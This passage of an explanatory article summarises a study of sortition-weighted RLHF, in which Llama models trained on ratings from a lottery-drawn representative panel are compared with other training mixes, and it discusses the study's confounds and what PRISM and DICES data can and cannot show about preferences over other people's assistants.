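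Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested that directly. Sortition means choosing people by lottery, as organisers do for citizens' assemblies. From 1,394 PRISM raters, they drew a panel of 145 that roughly matched American adults on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. Their lottery raises the lowest chance any rater has of being selected as far as the quotas allow, so that people with rare combinations of characteristics aren't excluded.

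They trained one model, the Hard Panel, only on this panel's ratings. Another, the Soft Panel, used everyone's ratings but weighted them by each person's chance of selection. They compared these with a model trained on all the ratings equally and one trained on PRISM's representative American sample. All started from the same versions of Llama, Meta's open model, with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters.

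The test used 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had written and voted on for an earlier project. The researchers generated 40 questions per principle, and GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers to each question five times. The scores below are for the largest version, with 4 points for first place and 0 for last.

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
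| PRISM's American sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All ratings, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No training on ratings | – | – | 1.49 |

The Hard Panel model beat the model trained on all ratings in 61.8% of direct comparisons, and the Soft Panel model beat it in 52.0%. The five models ranked in the same order at all three sizes, and the panels' advantage grew with size.

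The large gap between the two panel methods is a reason to doubt that representation explains most of the gain. Sana and colleagues prove that the Soft Panel's training objective equals the Hard Panel's objective averaged over every panel the lottery could draw. If representation explained most of the gain, the two should have done about equally well. The Hard Panel may have done better by chance, since the researchers drew only one. All the models also trained for the same number of steps, so the Hard Panel's model went through its ratings about 20 times, while the models trained on everyone's ratings went through theirs twice.

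Sana and colleagues partly checked this by training the two models with less data for fewer steps, so that their parameters changed about as much as the others'. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly, but the Hard Panel model was still trained on each rating about 12 times. A model trained on 145 raters drawn without quotas would be a better test, but none of the five was trained this way.

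The Soft Panel's 2-point advantage is easier to attribute to weighting, but it may come from preventing people who rated more answers from having more influence, rather than from demographic balance. The results for both methods are also limited because only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States and a language model judged the answers.

None of these results shows that minority raters gained, because Sana and colleagues scored the models against one set of principles for everyone. A representative panel corrects for missing or underrepresented raters, but it reproduces the population's majority, so if seven in ten people prefer A, seven in ten members of a perfectly representative panel will prefer A.

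### Preferences about other people's assistants

None of the studies described here measures nosy preferences or conflicts between raters' rights. Kirk and colleagues mention preferences that may be incompatible with other people's interests, such as when some people want an "anti-woke" model that argues and others want a neutral one. But the participants' ratings don't show whether either group would object to the other having the model it wants.

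PRISM also asked people to write instructions for how an AI should always behave, but didn't distinguish their own assistant from everyone's. The safety ratings in DICES come closer to measuring what people want from other people's assistants, because each rater judged a conversation that somebody else had started. They show whether raters thought an answer was unsafe, but not whether they would let another adult receive it anyway. Nobody can estimate from these data how often two people, like Ann and Ben, each care more about the other's assistant than about their own.
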